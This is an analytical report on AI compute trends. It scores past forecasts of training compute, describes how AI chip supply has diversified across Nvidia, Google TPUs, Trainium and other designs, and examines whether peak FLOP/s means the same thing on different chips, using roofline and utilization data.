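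According to Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Training compute grew 3.6x and algorithmic efficiency 3.0x. Cotra and Davidson had expected about 1.3x from algorithms, which implies 2.8x from compute. Their forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.3 a year for compute and 2.3 for algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training runs lengthened by 1.4x a year, which is enough to explain the whole shortfall in compute.

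When the report came out, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that this assumption has hardly mattered so far, but he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing how little evidence supported the algorithmic forecast. Cotra had warned readers that her hardware prices were the least robust numbers in the report and that she had spent the least time on algorithms. By 2022 she had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

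### From the world's chips to one training run

Dean's *Compute Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research within three years. He started with the supply of chips, assuming that their efficiency, or performance per unit of chip area, would keep growing at the historical rate reported by Epoch AI, 1.35x a year. He expected the total chip area produced to grow 1.65x a year, limited by the supply of fast memory and of the packaging that connects it to the processor. Together, these rates implied that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25x a year. He treated Nvidia's leading chips as a good guide to the average chip, partly because rivals such as Google's TPUs depend on advances by the same manufacturer, TSMC.

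The forecasts of supply and spending have held up well. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later, a rise of 2.2x. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's findings, reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. Dean also expected the leading AI company to spend $40 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and was increasing its spending 4x a year. At that rate, it would spend about $35 billion in 2026. Dean's example of a leading company was OpenAI, but his forecast was about the size of the budget, and at least one company came close to it.

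The forecast for a single training run was less accurate. In the scenario, the leading company uses 10^27 FLOP to train a model called Agent-0, which it finishes in May 2025. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 reached about half the compute forecast for Agent-0, two months after Agent-0 was due.

A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the difference. Dean's figures give the leading company 6% of a world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, and 40% of that share, or about 240,000, for training Agent-0. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips of that class. At the 30% utilization that Dean assumes, it could have performed 10^27 operations in a little over six months. A run that began then would have finished in the autumn, so part of the error is in the timing. The rest reflects how much of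 their capacity developers chose to put into one model. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, called the Agent-0 forecast increasingly plausible, but it also noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's supply of chips was growing at the time.

Dean predicted that the second model, Agent-1, would arrive in February 2026 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute. Nobody can score that prediction until there are compute estimates for the leading laboratories' 2026 models. Agent-2 is due in March 2027 with 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

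AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Those figures combine compute with many other measures, so they don't show how accurate Dean's forecast was.

### Two forecasts that are not yet due

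Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, argued that AI able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less was very unlikely within twenty years. They expected hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, mostly through chip design. That is 1.36x a year, so even their ceiling is close to the historical trend. They considered the cost of running AI but gave no budget for training it. Their deadline for hardware is 2038, and three years of data cannot distinguish their ceiling from a somewhat slower or faster rate.

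Cotra's hardware forecast was similar, although she thought transformative AI far more likely. She sketched how FLOP per dollar might rise 144-fold over about 20 years, or 1.28x a year, with a factor of 3 from smaller, more efficient transistors, 6 from chip designs specialised for deep learning, and 8 from cheaper production. So both forecasts already relied on specialised designs to keep the trend going. Cotra and the two sceptics disagreed mainly about software and about how much computation human-level AI would need.

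*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fitted a curve to price-performance since 1900 and found that the doubling time had been shrinking, to about 0.93 years by 2023. Extending the curve to 2030 gives roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, compared with 10-fold if growth stays exponential. The author acknowledged that the result depends heavily on how the curve is fitted.

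Although 2030 is some way off, the curve implies at least a ninefold gain in the first three years. Dean's figures show only a twofold gain in 16-bit performance per dollar of ownership cost from Nvidia's H100 to its successor, the B200. Both are expensive data-centre chips, and other products may offer cheaper computation. The starting point is also uncertain. The author's table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 83 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format. A commenter pointed out that this was the speed of the card's general-purpose circuits, and that its matrix circuits could reach 661 trillion at 8 bits. Using the higher figure raises the card's price-performance eightfold, nearly as much as three years of the predicted growth.

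### Which errors were larger

The table gives the most checkable prediction from each forecast. Where a forecaster gave price-performance and spending separately, the predicted compute is their product.

| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Spending or quantity assumption | Prediction | What happened | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | None separately | None separately | 2 × 10^28 FLOP by May 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | Number of chips and run length |
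| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 | $1 billion run by 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | Price-performance about 3x too low, spending 1.5x to 3.5x too high |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024 | $35 million run by end of 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 5 × 10^25 | Spending 5x to 11x too low, price-performance 3x to 6x too low |
| Dean, 2025 | Chip efficiency up 1.35x a year | Chip area up 1.65x a year, 40% of leader's compute for training | 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 | 5 × 10^26 by July 2025 | Probably timing and the capacity given to one run |
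| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | At most 100-fold gain in 15 years | None for training | Due 2038 | Cannot be scored yet | – |
| *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, 2023 | 1,000-fold gain by 2030 | None | Due 2030 | Cannot be scored yet | – |

Past forecasts were usually less wrong about hardware than about other factors. Among those that can be scored, forecasts of price-performance were off by a factor of three to six, and forecasts of spending by up to a factor of 11. The extended OpenAI trend was off by a factor of 400, almost entirely because developers did not add chips and training time as fast as the trend required. In Cotra's forecast, however, the errors in price and budget were about equally large.

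The smallest errors in the table may be unreliable because the compute figures are themselves estimates. Dean's twofold miss is within the margin of error of even Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates, and Cotra's forecast may look nearly perfect only because of the estimate used for Grok 4.

Over longer periods, errors in growth rates matter more than errors in the starting figures, and they too were larger for spending than for price-performance. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, which is equivalent to price-performance growing 1.18x a year, while the measured rate was about 1.4x. They expected spending to grow 1.09x a year, compared with a measured rate of 2.4x or more. If both measured rates held for five years, the forecasts would be too low by a factor of about 2.3 for price-performance and about 50 for spending.

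The tournament's organisers have since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives no separate result for the compute questions. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the group's median answers did not clearly beat it either. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The superforecasters would also have done better to extend the trend for spending on training runs, which was changing quickly. Hadshar notes that many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

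## How far have the chips used for training diversified?

Some of the largest training runs of the past decade used no Nvidia chips. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on Google's TPUs in 2019, and Google used them to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which held the record for training compute in May 2024. The growth rates measured since 2018 therefore already cover more than one company's designs. More companies now supply AI chips in quantity, but most of those chips work in much the same way.

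### How the designs differ

The smallest differences are between one generation of Nvidia GPU and the next. A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel, with tensor cores for matrix multiplication. Most of its memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the main chip. The GPU copies numbers from HBM into SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory on the main chip, multiplies them, and writes the results back. Nvidia has kept this design since the V100 but changed the proportions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The next generation, Blackwell, joins two pieces of silicon in each GPU, and customers mostly buy it in racks of 72 linked GPUs.

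Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend also combine matrix circuits with HBM. AMD's chips are GPUs much like Nvidia's. The TPU and Trainium multiply numbers in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so each number fetched from memory is used in many multiplications. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives figures for an Amazon server with 144 of the newest Trainium chips. They work out to 2.5 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic and 144 gigabytes of memory per chip. On paper, each chip is similar to Nvidia's H200 but about a quarter faster.

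According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and three companies make most of the HBM. Better transistors or memory can therefore reach Nvidia and its American rivals at around the same time. Huawei is the exception because US export controls have forced it to use a separate manufacturing chain.

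A few companies have changed the arrangement of memory and computation more thoroughly. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared three of these designs with GPUs and other accelerators:

- Cerebras makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, which would normally yield dozens of chips, and spreads SRAM across it next to the arithmetic units.
- Groq's chip has only SRAM. Its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes the timing of every operation in advance.
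- SambaNova's chip is a mesh of memory and arithmetic units that software rearranges to suit the model, so data can pass from one operation to the next with fewer trips to main memory.

Two other companies go further. d-Matrix performs multiplications inside the memory, and Taalas builds the parameters of one model into the circuitry. A Taalas chip can't be used to train a new model, because training changes the parameters.

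### Who supplies the computing capacity

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Google came second, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the capacity of its TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. It also puts Google's chips of all kinds at 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 25% of the world total. That implies a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which TPUs made up nearly a fifth. Amazon, AMD and Huawei together had less than 15%.

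TPU production then rose quickly. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You (2026) estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce the chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Google was also moving to more powerful TPUs. That quarter's shipments equaled half the TPU capacity that existed at the end of 2025.

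Nvidia was growing too, so Google's share rose much less than those figures suggest. If the world's stock grew 2.6x a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it gained around 8 or 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs would make up roughly a quarter of that new capacity, compared with nearly a fifth of the earlier stock. Google's gain may not last, because Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

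Nvidia's newer chips have changed the world's stock of AI chips more than its rivals' chips have. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates, puts Nvidia's Blackwell generation at 50% of all peak 8-bit capacity by mid-2026. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips only in late 2024.

The shares are estimates, and some have been revised substantially. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and chip prices, then checks them against the company's statements. It estimated 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive had announced 3 million. For TPUs, it uses Broadcom's earnings and estimated production costs per chip. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36%, mostly because it now assumed that Google had switched to newer TPU models sooner. Without that revision,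 the TPU share at the end of 2025 would be about 16%. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after finding a direct disclosure by the company. A change of a few percentage points in any company's share could therefore be an artefact of the method.

Market shares reported in the press can leave out chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia's AI chip supremacy* reports that Nvidia has 92% of the AI chip market and had nearly $200 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2025, which would leave about $17 billion for all other companies. But the article also reports that TPUs alone generated tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the 92% figure probably excludes many of the chips designed by cloud companies.

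Chip counts, by contrast, can overstate diversification. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* cites analysts at the research firm Omdia who expect custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028. At the end of 2025, the average Nvidia chip had about twice the peak performance of the average chip from its competitors, so custom chips could outnumber GPUs while GPUs still supplied most of the capacity. The performance gap may be closing, since the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

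China has moved furthest from Nvidia. Over the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls halted official Nvidia exports. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented foreign computers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A switch to Huawei's Ascend chips could therefore change how Chinese developers train their models without much affecting the largest training runs worldwide.

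### What the frontier models trained on

Ownership figures don't show which chips trained which models, so outsiders depend mostly on developers for that information. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compiles public evidence on training hardware. The table combines some of its findings with other statements.

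| Model | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | Google TPUs | Google's technical report |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Nvidia H100s | Meta's technical report |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Nvidia GPUs | Ríos and colleagues |
| Amazon Nova Pro (2024) | Trainium and Nvidia GPUs | Epoch AI data in Ríos and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Nvidia GPUs in the Colossus cluster | xAI's announcement |
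| Gemini 3 (2025) | TPUs only | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend | Press reports, unconfirmed by DeepSeek |
| OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models | Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, in unknown proportions | Public reports in Ríos and colleagues |

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. Gemini is the clearest evidence that a developer can stay at the frontier without Nvidia's chips, though Google had the advantage of designing the chip, its software and the model together.

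OpenAI and Anthropic matter most for current forecasts but disclose the least about their training hardware. Both have public ties to several chip suppliers, but neither says which hardware trained a given model. Anthropic had to publish more when it prepared to sell shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) quotes the filing on the company's mix of Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but the passage doesn't give the share of each.

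Anthropic could train a frontier model without Nvidia, judging by the number of Amazon chips it uses. Tom's Hardware reports that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic at an Amazon site in Indiana by October 2025. Each has a peak 8-bit speed of about 1.3 petaFLOP/s, so at peak 8-bit speed they equal some 330,000 H100s, well above the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. However, Anthropic may have used many of the Trainium2 chips to serve customers rather than train models.

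Evidence about which chips were used for training can be weak even for an open model. Press reports say that DeepSeek trained V4 partly on Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek's own documents do not mention training on them. Of the notable laboratories that Ríos and colleagues checked, only China's Zhipu AI had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### An audit of 4,000 open models

Ríos and colleagues also tried to identify the hardware used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. They used a program to search each model's description page, and its code repository and research paper where these existed, for terms associated with particular chips. Strong evidence, such as a mention of Nvidia's programming platform CUDA, could be enough to identify the hardware. When the evidence was weaker, a language model decided.

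Of the 3,876 models counted, 1,581 (41%) had signs of Nvidia hardware, and at least 40% had no usable sign of any chip. Nvidia's share among models with some evidence of the chip used was therefore at least two thirds.

The method may overstate that share, because model pages often include sample code for running the model on an Nvidia GPU, and a mention of CUDA there isn't evidence of which chips trained it. The audit also weights every model equally, so a small text classifier trained for an afternoon on one GPU counts as much as a model trained for months on thousands. The 41% is therefore a poor guide to where most training compute comes from.

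The paper concludes that training hardware has diversified in the last year, but its audit can't establish this alone because it covers a single date. For change over time, the paper relies on Epoch's data on notable models, in which Google's TPUs appear from 2017 and Huawei's chips from 2023. Those data show more suppliers, but disclosure is poor there too, with training hardware reported for only 38% of closed models.

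### Where the unconventional designs are used

The audit did not track Cerebras or SambaNova chips, so it could not have measured how often developers train on them. Ríos and colleagues name one example of each. Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on its own chips. The largest has 13 billion parameters and, at the 20 tokens per parameter that the company used, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/25,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. SambaNova used its chips to make BLOOMChat by further training BLOOM, an existing model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's developers had done the far larger original training on Nvidia GPUs.

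No developer has publicly reported using any of these designs for the main training run of a frontier model. For Groq, limited memory is a large part of the reason. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to 6.5 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. About 81 H100s could hold this data, compared with about 28,000 of Groq's first chips, which have 230 megabytes of SRAM each.

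Running a model takes much less memory than training it, and fast SRAM helps most when a chip must read all the parameters to produce each token. Golden and colleagues describe Groq's chip as an accelerator for inference. Cerebras is less limited by memory because it can keep parameters in a separate memory unit and stream them to the wafer as needed, so its machines can train large models. The obstacles to a frontier training run on Cerebras hardware are therefore more likely to be cost, software and the supply of machines than the basic design.

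The financial news site Parameter reports that Nvidia acquired Groq's inference technology for $20 billion to counter competition from TPUs. If Nvidia sells many chips based on that technology, some of the computing capacity it sells will be poorly suited to training.

Google is separating training from inference within a more conventional design. Its eighth-generation TPU comes as two chips, the 8t and the 8i. The 8t, which Google is developing with MediaTek, is presumably for training, as its name suggests. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the 8i had more memory and bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, and was optimised for inference, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. He said that Ironwood was optimised for inference too. Developers can still train on such chips, since extra memory and bandwidth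 also help with training.

OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno, began shipping in the same quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Tan as saying that it outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell for inference. The comparison needs independent testing because Broadcom makes money from the chip, but even Broadcom is promoting it for inference.

Reinforcement learning could blur the distinction between training and inference chips, because much of the work is generating answers. A developer could generate them on inference chips and update the parameters on GPUs or TPUs. But mixing chips in this way can make training less stable. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ríos and colleagues explain that different chips add in different orders, and that the small discrepancies build up across a model's layers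 until its behaviour changes. The model that generated the answers would then differ slightly from the one being updated. Engineers can reduce this mismatch once they have found it.

### What slows a switch

Moving to another company's chips means rebuilding much of the software around them. Nvidia's customers can use years of tuned CUDA code, while a newer supplier has to write its own version of each common operation. Golden and colleagues tested eight kinds of accelerator and identified programming as a main bottleneck. Compiling a model on the newer designs could take up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. At that rate, a model that compiles in one second on a GPU would take 83 minutes, which would seriously slow researchers who change their models many times a day. Compiling for a chip like Groq's takes more work because the compiler must plan every movement of data before the program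 starts.

Software support varied widely. Google's TPU and Intel's Gaudi, both fairly conventional designs, had the most mature software after the GPUs, followed by Cerebras and SambaNova, with Groq last. Some of the tests used old hardware, including the first generation of Gaudi, so they may understate how mature the software is now. The tests covered inference, so they also don't show how well any of these systems would handle a training run that lasts for months.

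Networking is another obstacle, because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. A chip that is very fast on its own can lose that advantage when many are connected. Golden and colleagues measured Groq's chip at up to 300 times the speed of an H100 on individual operations. But running a 70-billion-parameter model takes anywhere from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on how much memory each has. When they modelled a system of that size, Groq was among the best options for generating text only if they ignored the time the chips spent communicating. Nvidia also supplies the networking that joins its GPUs, so a buyer who switches to another supplier may have to replace the network as well as the chips.

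AI methods have also adapted to the chips researchers already had. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery", meaning that an idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea would have been better on different machines. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the key training method by the 1980s, but deep networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers began running them on GPUs built for video games. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also spread partly because it consists largely of large matrix multiplications that GPUs can do in parallel.

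This favours new chips that resemble the old ones. With a good deal of engineering, a TPU or Trainium can run the models that developers already train on GPUs, because the arithmetic is the same. A chip that works best on a different kind of model has few customers until researchers develop that kind of model, and they have little reason to do so while the chip is rare. Custom chips can strengthen the cycle, because a chip made for today's models gives its owner a reason to keep building similar ones. Tan, for example, attributed Jalapeno's performance to its design around OpenAI's own workloads.

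The largest developers can most easily afford to switch chips. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can employ engineers to adapt its software, and a modest saving per operation soon covers the expense. Shortages also lead companies to use whatever chips they can get. Anthropic's use of four suppliers shows that savings and shortages can outweigh the inconvenience of switching, although all four sell chips built around matrix units and HBM.

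## Does a FLOP/s mean the same thing on different chips?

Critics of peak FLOP/s as a metric argue that it is a poor guide to how much computation a chip will deliver, and that it is getting worse. Training runs often reach less than half of a chip's peak. Newer designs also differ from GPUs in their memory, their number formats and the operations their circuits perform. The critics therefore think that two chips with the same peak FLOP/s can do different amounts of useful work, and that a trend fitted to GPUs will mislead forecasters as other designs spread.

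For training compute, most differences in what a FLOP/s means show up as differences in utilization. The model-based count, 6ND, gives the same total whether a developer trains the model on TPUs or GPUs. If a chip's peak figure overstates what it can do, the chip will show low utilization, and the hardware formula will still be right if that utilization is known. Forecasters usually have to guess it, but a guess that is off by the same factor every year shifts the forecast up or down without changing its growth rate. Utilization also has limited room to rise. A run at 40% of peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5, whereas chip speed grew about eightfold in six years.

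### One operation on two chips

The critics' clearest example of a chip on which a FLOP means something different is the RNGD accelerator from the South Korean company FuriosaAI. The chip performs tensor contractions instead of ordinary matrix multiplications. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a matrix is a two-dimensional tensor. Contracting two tensors means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products along a shared dimension. The critics say that a FLOP on this chip does more computation per unit of data than a FLOP on a GPU, and that the two chips' FLOP/s figures therefore measure different things.

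A small example suggests otherwise. Take eight texts of 1,000 tokens, with 4,096 numbers representing each token, and pass them through a layer whose parameters form a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Each number in the output takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the contraction needs

2 × 8 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP.

A GPU would stack the eight texts into one matrix with 8,000 rows and multiply it by the parameters. The total is the same because both chips do the same multiplications and additions.

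The chips can still differ in how much data they move. A chip that handles the tensor in its original shape may reuse each number more often, which would give it more "computation per unit of data", or higher arithmetic intensity. It may also waste less arithmetic. GPUs process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill the gaps with zeros. With blocks 128 columns wide, a matrix of 130 columns takes up two blocks, and nearly half the arithmetic is on zeros. MFU doesn't count that arithmetic, so a chip that avoids it will show higher utilization. A FLOP is the same unit on both chips, but FuriosaAI's design could do more useful work than a GPU with the same peak.

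Other features do change what a FLOP/s means. The most important is the number format, and sparsity also matters when a quoted peak counts operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Some experimental chips compute with analogue electrical signals and perform no separate additions or multiplications, so any FLOP/s figure for them depends on a conversion the manufacturer chose. This would be a serious problem if developers trained large models on analogue chips, but the frontier runs with known hardware used digital GPUs, TPUs or Trainium.

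### The roofline

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate how much of a chip's peak a task can reach:

achieved FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

A chip's speed is limited by both its arithmetic units and the rate at which its memory supplies data. Suppose chip A has a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second (TB/s), while chip B has a peak of 500 teraFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 30 TB/s. On a task with 10 operations per byte, chip A's memory can support only 3 × 10 = 30 teraFLOP/s, while chip B's can support 300. On a task with 1,000 operations per byte, both memories are fast enough for each chip to reach its peak.

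| Operations per byte | Chip A, teraFLOP/s | Chip B, teraFLOP/s | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | B, by 10 times |
| 167 | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | A, by 2 times |

According to the data sheets, A is twice as fast as B. That ratio is correct for the last task but wrong by a factor of 20 for the first. No single number could rank the two chips correctly for both tasks.

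Large-batch pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, is close to the last row. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, with each number stored in two bytes, processing T tokens together takes 2 × T × 16,384² operations. The chip has to move 2 × (16,384² + 2 × T × 16,384) bytes for the parameters, inputs and outputs. The ratio is about 1 operation per byte for one token, about 10 for 10 tokens, about 1,000 for 1,140 tokens, and 4,096 for 8,192 tokens. In pretraining the developer has the whole text in advance, so each chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use every parameter thousands of times after reading it.

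Text generation is closer to the first row. A model can't produce a token until it has produced the one before, so each request supplies only one new token per step. Serving many users together lets the chip share each read of the parameters among them. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each user's earlier text, known as the key-value cache, and must read each user's cache separately. Larger batches therefore do little to reduce the amount of cache the chip reads per token.

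SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate how fast a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could generate tokens for a single user. The server's memory can deliver 64 TB/s. The open model GLM-5, stored in a 4-bit format, requires reading about 21 GB of parameters for each token, so the server can generate at most about 3,047 tokens per second. Each byte holds two 4-bit parameters, and each parameter is used in two operations, so there are about four operations per byte. At 64 TB/s, the eight GPUs together would perform about 256 teraFLOP/s, roughly a quarter of the 16-bit peak of one H100.

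The critics also object to bandwidth as a metric, because analysts usually track HBM bandwidth and Groq's chip has no HBM. That chip can read about 150 TB/s from its SRAM, about 19 times what a B200 reads from HBM. A worldwide total of HBM bandwidth leaves such chips out, but the roofline can include them if the analyst uses the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the parameters.

A bigger weakness of the roofline is that it ignores memory capacity. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, compares Nvidia's H200 with the H100 to isolate the effect of memory, because the two chips have the same arithmetic circuits but the H200 has more and faster memory. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text in the same time. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times the H100's, so much of the remaining gain probably comes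 from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 show a larger discrepancy. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, so the roofline predicts a gain of at most 1.5 times. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the largest gap came at 27 tokens per second per user, where each GB300 generated 2.83 times as many tokens as a GB200. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory (288 gigabytes against 192), which allowed a way of dividing the work that did not fit on the GB200.

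Inference tasks also differ widely. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, vary greatly in how much computation they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. A conversion rate between two chips' FLOP/s that holds for a chatbot may not hold for an agent that operates a computer.

### How much of the peak training runs reach

In the available figures, TPUs and GPUs have fairly similar utilization during pretraining, which suggests that their peak FLOP/s are comparable for this purpose despite their different designs. Google reported 46% utilization when it trained its PaLM language model on TPUs in 2022, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s.

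The gap between two generations of Nvidia GPU can be larger. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian language model trained on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100s. Utilization averaged 21% during pretraining, about half of Meta's figure.

| Model | Chip | Stage | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | TPU v4 | Pretraining | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | H100 | Pretraining | 38% to 43% |
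| EngGPT2, 2026 | A100 | Pretraining | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | A100 | Adapting to long texts | 14% |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | A100 | Mid-training on selected data | 8% |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | A100 | Post-training | About 8% |

The A100 itself is probably not the cause. Unlike Llama, EngGPT2 is a mixture of experts, with 8 of 64 experts active for each token in each layer. Moving tokens to the right experts takes time, and each expert receives only a fraction of the batch, so the matrix multiplications are smaller. Meta also had far more engineers, and its much larger run justified more work on tuning its software. A fair comparison of the chips would require training the same model on both.

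Utilization figures can also differ because of how developers calculate them. Llama's 400 teraFLOP/s per chip is 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak but 20% of its 8-bit peak, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. An average over a whole run will be lower than the figure for its fastest stretch. Utilization also depends on the estimate of how many operations the model requires. For EngGPT2, 6ND with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the team's hardware-based total for pretraining is 5.5 × 10^22. Using the lower total would reduce its utilization from 21% to 17%. Attention operations and the rounding of the parameter count to 3 billion may explain the difference.

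Utilization differs more between the stages of EngGPT2's training than between the chips in the table. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that it stayed well below 10% in post-training, and their totals for that stage imply an average of 8%. They explain that the arithmetic units sit idle because of token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation between chips, evaluation and small batches. Utilization was just as low in mid-training because of extra processing that depended on the data.

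This hardly affected EngGPT2's total because pretraining took 93% of the GPU-hours, so utilization over the whole project was still about 20%. If pretraining and post-training had each taken half the GPU-hours, the average would have been 14.5%. A developer who moved from EngGPT2's split to an even one would get about a quarter less training compute from each chip-hour without changing chips.

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, or attempts at tasks. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. A GB300's 8-bit peak is about 2.5 times an H100's. If all the GPUs ran at that peak for the full four weeks, they would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement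 learning would have taken 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 8% utilization, about three times as much as pretraining, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40%, about 15 times as much. This fivefold range comes entirely from the guess about utilization.

### Tests across manufacturers

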